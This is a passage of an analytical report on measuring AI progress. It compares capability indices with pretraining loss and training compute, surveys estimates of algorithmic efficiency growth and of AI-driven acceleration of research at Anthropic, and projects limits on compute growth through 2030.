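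Both methods also work with release date in place of compute, which makes it hard to tell how much compute contributes. The training compute of frontier models has grown by a fairly steady fivefold a year, so its logarithm and the release date carry nearly the same information. If scores rise by 14 points a year, for example, they also rise by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, which is the same trend in different units. Anything else that increased steadily over the same years, such as data quality or the number of researchers, would appear to predict capability just as well.

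Capability scores began rising faster in 2024, but training compute showed no clear change of pace, so compute can't be the whole explanation. With compute growing fivefold a year, the earlier gain of 6 points a year works out to about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the later gain of 14 points a year to about 20. Either something besides compute changed, or the same increase in compute began to raise scores more than twice as much. Some of the difference may also come from RL compute that outsiders did not count.

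### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders could compare released models only by their test scores. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code, going back to GPT-3.5. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI has since gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major new results in mathematics.

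These losses mean that the average probability (geometric mean) a model gives the correct next token is 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76.

Loss fell very unevenly. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, even though it came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. The current run of improvement began with GPT-5.3.

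METR's Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper line covers less than a year and only a few models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the fall is four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how METR fits the trend.

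Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic also tests on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

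Both curves show loss over time, and neither company gave the training compute for each point. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but wanted the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't tell whether a fall in loss came from a larger run, better data or a better method.

### Models with the same loss and different scores

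Kaplan used pairs of models to show that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. The table gives the figures that oaoage reports. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the index, which differs slightly from Epoch AI's. For example, o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and 147 on Epoch AI's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
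| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise by a smaller amount, from 130 to 133 to 140.

Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effect of the RL stage. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 gives a rough indication of that effect, because pretraining hardly changed between the two models and later training did. But reasoning models also write much more before answering, so the 15.5-point difference includes the benefit of extra computation at the time of use.

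Lower loss seems to help when the style of training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher on the ECI with a loss 0.028 lower. But the gain per unit of loss can't be constant. OpenAI's loss fell by more than 0.1 between GPT-5.2 and its best models of 2026, which at the same rate would have added more than 35 points. The ECI score rose only 17 points, from 152 for GPT-5.2 to 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since a company's lowest loss can belong to a model it has not yet released.

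In a research note on 5 December, METR wrote that it would expect a break in the trend of pretraining loss to show up in capability scores too, yet neither the ECI nor its own MCI has one in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR suggests that scores depend on both the quality of a model's predictions and how well it uses a long answer. OpenAI's reasoning models became much better at using long answers while their predictions did not improve, and in 2026 prediction began to improve again. If gains in prediction replaced some of the gains in reasoning, scores could keep rising at the same pace. METR offers this as a hypothesis, and its notes go through less review than its reports.

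Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested the relation on a larger set of 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of the base model behind each one, adjusting for differences in how the models divide text into tokens, and then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. Together, these two factors explained 90% of the variation in scores. For models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace remained when loss was held constant.

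Ivanov's regression supports Kaplan's claim without relying on a few chosen pairs. It also shows that loss is informative about capability, because the other half of the pace of improvement was associated with lower loss. But the leading companies' models may differ from the open-weight frontier, and Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to them. The study covers only reasoning models, so it doesn't measure the one-time gain from GPT-4o to o1.

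### Explanations for the fall in 2026

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that the sudden drop in OpenAI's loss may have come from applying accumulated improvements and unused compute in quick succession, rather than from AI beginning to speed up its own development. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before it released a model in March 2026 that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. The five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2 would have been enough for another large run.

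A rough calculation is consistent with this account. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, increasing compute fivefold each year lowers loss by about 8% a year. OpenAI's loss fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it, averaging about 6% a year over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. A long delay followed by a quick recovery would produce these numbers with no change in the underlying rate of progress. The comparison is only suggestive, because the law was fitted to web text rather than code and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute these models used. Catching up does not rule out some help from AI, but it does explain why Anthropic, which had no such delay, shows a milder break.

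The fall might also come partly from how loss is measured. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, because the company tests its models on code and developers have been emphasising code more in training. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it is no better at anything else. Ivanov measured the open-weight models' losses on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and the main result hardly depended on which one was used, so Ord's objection seems to matter little for open-weight models. Only OpenAI can say whether it changed its training mix more sharply in early 2026.

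OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code is small. This matters less because every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard or easy sample affects them all. But one company's code may still not represent text in general well. Mowshowitz doubts that the fall is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

A change in how the models divide text into tokens also complicates the comparison. OpenAI adopted a new scheme with GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for it. If the new scheme splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts exactly as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by more than the chart shows, and there would have been slightly more progress in the flat years than it appears. The change in tokens couldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its scheme again.

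Companies can also change a loss figure without changing what the model can do. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. Kaplan makes a similar point about less extreme choices, such as the training setup and test format.

### Whether equal steps in a score mean equal gains

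All these trends rest on the assumption that a step of a given size means the same thing everywhere on the scale. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis argues that no available measure of capability has this property. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. A gap in Elo ratings gives the chance that one player beats another, but it doesn't translate into anything beyond winning. Lewis compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130 only because of how psychologists constructed the scale. He compares loss to reaction time, which has physical units but is not itself a measure of intelligence.

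The formula behind the ECI illustrates his point. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, so the points are equal in that sense. But that equality follows from the choice of an S-shaped curve. A statistician could stretch the upper part of the scale, adjust the curve to match, and get the same predictions for every benchmark, yet a steady rise on the old scale could look like an acceleration on the new one.

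Loss has a similar problem, because nobody knows the lowest loss possible on OpenAI's code. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable loss if that floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.3. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki concedes that small reductions near the floor could bring large gains in ability. He expects new abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the link between a loss and a particular ability has so far been visible only in hindsight. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

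Lewis is right about the scales, but some findings depend only on the order of the models, which doesn't change when a scale is stretched. GPT-4.5 has lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, however the scale is stretched, so a model that predicts text better can be a less capable product.

Some comparisons of speed also hold when the scale is stretched. Suppose two companies' models pass through the same range of scores, one in six months and the other in a year. Stretching that part of the scale changes both speeds by the same factor, so the first company is still moving twice as fast. Claims about the speed of the frontier as a whole depend more on the choice of scale, because the scores before and after 2024 lie on different parts of it.

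Lewis also suspects that the 2024 acceleration appears in both the ECI and time horizon because the two share a flaw. Researchers design new tests around what current models can and can't do, and companies train their models to do well on those tests. The best reply is that Anthropic's acceleration came about a year after OpenAI's, whereas a flaw in the tests should have raised both companies' scores together. This suggests a change in how each company trained its models. It doesn't show how much of the acceleration was a gain in general ability, because a company that had just begun large-scale RL on problems with checkable answers would improve most on tests made up of such problems.

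## Separating more compute from better methods

By most estimates, better methods and data cut the training compute needed for a given level of capability several-fold each year. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so it is hard to say which has contributed more to AI progress. Some methods help only in large training runs, and companies use a lot of compute to discover new methods, so the two contributions are hard to separate even in principle. Their relative contributions may also be changing, because AI has begun to speed up research at Anthropic and perhaps elsewhere.

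### Effective compute

Suppose a new method lets developers reach a certain capability with a third of the compute they needed before. A model trained with the new method should then perform as well as one trained with the old method on three times as much compute. Researchers express this as

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute the methods of a chosen base year would need to reach the same capability. It includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, so Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, prefers "software progress" to the more common "algorithmic progress".

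If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15×. After three years, training compute is up 125-fold, efficiency 27-fold and effective compute about 3,400-fold. A developer who kept training compute constant would still have 27 times as much effective compute.

Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which gives one way to calculate each factor's share of the growth. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70 and that of 3 is 0.48, so compute contributes 0.70 of the total 1.18, or 59%. The table shows how the shares change if efficiency grows faster while compute keeps growing fivefold.

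| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Share from compute | Share from methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 59% | 41% |
| 6× | 30× | 47% | 53% |
| 10× | 50× | 41% | 59% |

Better methods contribute more than half of progress if efficiency grows faster than training compute, which grows about fivefold a year. Published estimates of efficiency growth fall both above and below that rate.

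### Estimates of efficiency growth

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a scaling formula in which better methods make each parameter and each token count for more as time passes. By the 6ND rule, the two rates of improvement add:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

T_N, T_D and T_C are the doubling times for effective parameters, effective data and effective compute, counting only the gains from better methods. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

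The team's preferred version of the formula gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3. When the team pooled the ten versions that best predicted results left out of the fit, the median hardly changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months.

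In December 2025, Ho and colleagues published another estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, based on benchmark scores merged into one scale. Their main method gave growth of about 6× a year, with intervals from 2× to 50× across families of models. A simpler regression on the same kind of data gave 20×, and a more direct comparison of models gave 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

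Many estimates come from a simpler procedure, in which researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell. Few models qualify at any one level, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated from that pair alone, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Aaron Scher used this procedure in 2025 and got a median of 16× a year.

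Statistical models avoid some of this noise but rely on stronger assumptions. Ho's model assumed that every company has equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. In 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated growth at 3×.

| Estimate | Evidence | Efficiency growth per year | Range |
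|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of pretraining loss | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6× | 2–50× (95%, across model families) |
| Scher, 2025 | Compute needed for fixed levels of capability | 16× (overall guess 20×) | 2–200× (80%, for the guess) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
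| Ho, writing for Epoch AI | Overall judgement, including the RL stage | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Even the narrowest of these ranges is wide. Ho recalculated the 2024 estimate with newer data and gives it an interval of 1.5× to 64×. But every central estimate is above 2×, and individual cases are consistent with this. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU. Ho calculates that gains of this kind imply growth of 2× to 5× a year. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year".

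### Methods that pay off only at scale

The definition of effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that this is false for the most important methods.

In one study, researchers trained modern transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, at several small scales and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP, around the scale of GPT-3, gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times.

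Two changes account for most of this. The researchers estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers supplied 72% of the gain at 2023 scales, measured in logarithms. Most of the rest came from training smaller models on more text, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the other innovations that the researchers tested together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and by about the same proportion at every scale.

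Algorithmic progress has been much slower for small models than the headline figures imply. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold over ten years. For models trained with 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold, or 35% a year, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law over the same period.

Methods of this kind make it hard to tell whether a gain came from new ideas or more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM at about 91-fold at the scale used when the transformer was introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 352-fold at 2023 scales. Even if nobody had thought of anything new between those dates, someone who measured efficiency against the LSTM would record growth of about 25% a year, while someone who measured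 it against the transformer would record none.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the problem explicit. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Researchers then work out A by dividing C by T, much as economists treat any growth in output that labour and capital can't explain as technological progress. Now suppose that methods help only up to the scale of the training run, so that

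C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is 100 and compute, T, is 10. C is then 10 × 10, or 100. If T rises to 100 and methods stay the same, C rises to 10,000. The standard formula divides C by T, which gives 10 before the increase and 100 after it. A researcher using that formula would conclude that methods had improved tenfold, when only compute had changed.

This formula is a deliberately extreme case. The same paper suggests that developers may have found mostly large-scale methods because their compute was growing. If compute had stayed constant, they might have looked for ideas that work at a constant scale.

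Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion is small in AI companies' own figures. A year of compute growth inflates the measurement much less than the decade that separates LSTMs from modern transformers. In his invented example, a company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could test the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold.

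Davidson is guessing at how companies do this calculation, and Gundlach and colleagues' results also have limitations. They used no more than 10^18 FLOP in any experiment, so their figures for 10^23 FLOP extend the trend by five orders of magnitude. They also measured loss rather than skills and did not cover the RL stage.

### Experiments, data and reinforcement learning

Finding better methods also takes compute, because companies have to test ideas in trial runs, some of which have to be large. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho adds that training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

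An estimate based on the compute used in final training runs credits the gain from a new method to methods, even if the company needed thousands of chips for experiments to find it. Companies have increased compute for experiments and for final runs over the same years, so it is hard to tell from past data how quickly methods would have improved without the extra experiments.

Some engineering work is counted as more compute rather than better methods. As chips become faster and training runs use more of them, keeping them busy takes constant effort. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company that maintains the same utilisation each year appears to have made no algorithmic progress, only to have trained with more compute. Without the engineering, much of that compute would have been wasted.

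Data is a larger problem. Ho thinks that better data, not better algorithms, accounts for most of the growth in efficiency. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek V3, released almost six years later. If methods had become 10× as efficient each year, DeepSeek V3's would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not that different. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text chosen for the skills they wanted, and began to spend billions of dollars on data.

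Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can make efficiency gains look larger than they are. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's capability and took 3% as much compute to train. It required BERT to be trained first, so the two models together took 103% of BERT's compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's share, which makes this look like a 33-fold gain in efficiency. Distillation also mainly reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, while the definition of effective compute implies that any gain in efficiency would let a developer reach new capabilities with the original amount of compute.

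Data may not explain all of the growth, though. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found rapid growth, and Ho says he is not convinced that data can fully account for it.

The effect of the RL stage on an estimate of progress depends on how capability is measured. From GPT-4o to o1, pretraining loss shows no progress, while benchmarks show a large gain. If researchers leave out o1's RL compute because OpenAI never published it, they credit the whole benchmark gain to methods. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models were about ten times as efficient as earlier models on science and mathematics tests. This may partly explain why the benchmark-based estimate of 2025 is higher than the loss-based one of 2024.

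### Two views of what dominates

In his December 2026 post, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI says almost the opposite on its dashboard: "The story is dominated by scale." But it also says at the start of its topic page, *AI software progress*, that not all progress comes from more and better hardware.

The disagreement is partly about which models to count. For the most compute-intensive models, which Epoch AI tracks, methods contribute more than compute does only if efficiency grows more than 5× a year, which is possible but far from certain. For most of the Claude models released in 2026, training compute has grown by at most about 2.4× a year since GPT-3. At that rate, methods contribute 56% of the growth in effective compute if efficiency grows 3× a year, and 67% if it grows 6×. Kaplan's claim therefore holds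 for these models on most central estimates. Ho also observes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

Kaplan's claim is also compatible with his remark that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company could use the same 10^26 FLOP to train every new model while doubling its compute for experiments each year. All of its progress would count as better methods, because training compute never changes, but that progress might still slow sharply if the company lost the chips it uses for experiments. Compute would then be one of the things that produce the better methods directly responsible for progress.

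Epoch AI's description is easier to defend if "scale" includes this compute for research. It is also better supported for earlier years, when developers were rapidly enlarging their training runs and had not begun large-scale RL. Kaplan is better placed than outsiders to judge recent years because he can see Anthropic's experiments, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without compute figures for individual Claude models.

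### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Research also needs labour, and AI now supplies some of it. In November 2026 METR published its assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

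The main public evidence is the AECI, on which METR puts the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

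METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including METR's reasons for the figure.

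Anthropic's figures were already close to METR's. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two, though Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that the company can plausibly attribute to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

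Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

1. Training compute supplies part of the growth in effective compute, and AI has not sped up that part. Let c be the yearly growth in the logarithm of training compute and m the same for efficiency. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, m must rise by a factor k such that c + km = 2(c + m), which gives k = 2 + c/m. Cotra puts k at about 2.5 to 3. By this formula, methods would have supplied between half and two-thirds of the earlier growth. She then uses a range of 2 to 3, since both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
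2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If AI adds only labour, speeding up discovery by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much of it.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the figure is about 10.

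She means that researchers accomplish in one day what used to take ten, which is worth more than hiring ten times as many people.

The second step is the most fragile because it depends on how labour and experiment compute are weighted, which nobody has measured well. If labour counted for 30% of discovery and experiment compute for 70%, the same speed-up would take 10 to 39 times as much labour. With the weights reversed, it would take 2.7 to 4.8 times as much. The calculation also assumes that experiment compute did not grow unusually fast, and Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year.

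Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her estimate, but this is weak support. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of the company's staff for its small sample and the wording of its questions, and warned that people struggle to judge such effects accurately. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021 to 2025. This figure is firmer, but the pace of discovery could have risen much less than the amount of code.

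### What automated research does to the link with compute

If AI keeps speeding up research, training compute will become a poorer guide to progress. Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 6×, so effective compute grows 30×. If research then speeds up enough to double the growth rate on a log scale, effective compute grows 900× a year. If training compute still grows only 5×, efficiency must grow 180×, and compute's share of the growth on that scale falls from 47% to 24%. Forecasts that rely on training compute would miss most of the growth, and a fixed compute threshold would become outdated sooner.

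Some researchers think that progress could accelerate even if companies stopped adding chips. In this scenario, a software intelligence explosion, AI does all the research, and each gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more of it. The outcome depends on a parameter r. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Once AI does the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the rate of research, so each doubling of efficiency takes

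2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each takes twice as long, and the process fizzles out. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1 and depend on the efficiency figures discussed above. Researchers commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, so r is about twice as large if efficiency has grown 10× a year instead of 3×. Correcting for methods that depend on scale lowers r, because training runs would not grow in this scenario. In Davidson's invented example, the correction lowers r by about a quarter. He considers this minor, but it would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9, below the threshold.

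Ho expects a shortage of compute to prevent the most extreme outcomes, though he gives a 15% chance of efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a year. Cotra thinks a simple extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration points to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

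Compute would still matter in all of these cases, because AI systems that do research run on chips and need more chips for their experiments. Capabilities would be linked to a company's total supply of compute rather than the size of one training run. To learn how strong that link is, Davidson wants AI companies to publish how well each year's new methods perform on the previous year's compute budget.

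## How long compute growth can last, and what a slowdown would do

Developers could probably keep multiplying training compute several-fold a year until about 2030, but some sources of that growth are running out. If training runs get much longer, developers would do better to wait and start with better chips and methods. The computing power of new AI chips is also growing only half as fast as training compute. In one model, a slowdown would delay the most demanding AI capabilities by several years. Other forecasters expect AI to take over much of AI research before a slowdown could have that effect.

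### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The compute used in a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses, how long the chips run and how fast each one is. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each factor has grown among frontier models since 2018. The last column gives each factor's approximate share of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
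|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

These three rates multiply to 3.6, less than the measured 4.17-fold annual growth in training compute. The gap arises because Epoch AI knows the number of chips for some models and the length of the training run for others, so each rate describes a slightly different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17. The fivefold trend is higher partly because it covers only language models since 2020.

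Compute growth can also be split into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. On Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises by 49%. Together, these multiply compute by 5.2 a year, close to the fivefold trend. Spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on a log scale. If training budgets stopped rising, compute would take four years to grow as much as it now grows in one. The gains per dollar have also been uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

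Longer runs are the first source likely to dry up. Among the largest language models, run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, but a company that waits before starting a run can use better chips and methods. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts L years before then. A longer run gives it more computing time but commits it to older technology. If chips and methods together improve at a logarithmic rate g, the effective compute it ends up with is proportional to

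L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold per dollar, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. At the current pace, runs will reach that length in about May 2027, though the interval for the date stretches from August 2025 to September 2029.

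The limit on run length is lower if methods improve faster. With sixfold yearly gains, the central estimate from one of the benchmark studies, the formula gives 5.7 months, and the trend would have reached that length in early 2026. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers add chips faster, which they could do by building bigger data centres or spreading one run across several.

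### Power, chips and data

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The table shows the largest run that each constraint would allow, with chips counted in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power).

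| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Unavoidable delays within a run | n/a | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

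Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so power would have to grow about 200-fold, to roughly 6 GW. If runs stayed at Llama's 72 days, the same compute would need about 17 GW.

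Data could also become a constraint. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use about 820 trillion tokens, twice the low end of Epoch AI's range for available data. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and Epoch AI thought images, video and audio could plausibly triple the available data. It left synthetic text out of its figures but thought such text could add substantially to them.

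A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, found a tighter technical limit of about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 projection. Chips that share a training run have to exchange results constantly, and with enough chips the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers might get past this limit by processing much more text in each training step, but beyond a certain point larger steps make training less efficient.

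### The 2024 projection so far

The largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, in line with the projection, from roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to an estimated 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in July 2025. At that rate, the largest run would have used five times Grok 4's compute by September 2026, but Epoch AI knew of none larger than Grok 4's. If no developer exceeds Grok 4's compute before the end of 2026, the largest run will have to grow 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

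A shortage of large sites doesn't explain the pause. The campuses of at least 1 GW that Epoch AI forecast for 2030 have started to appear four years early. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that many chips could perform about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, nine times the total used to train Grok 4. But several companies share the site, and they may be using it to run experiments or serve customers.

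Growth in the size of the largest data centers looks somewhat slower over the next few years. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site it expects by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months from now. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so a larger site that could be ready by then would probably have to be under construction already.

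### Chip sales and capital spending

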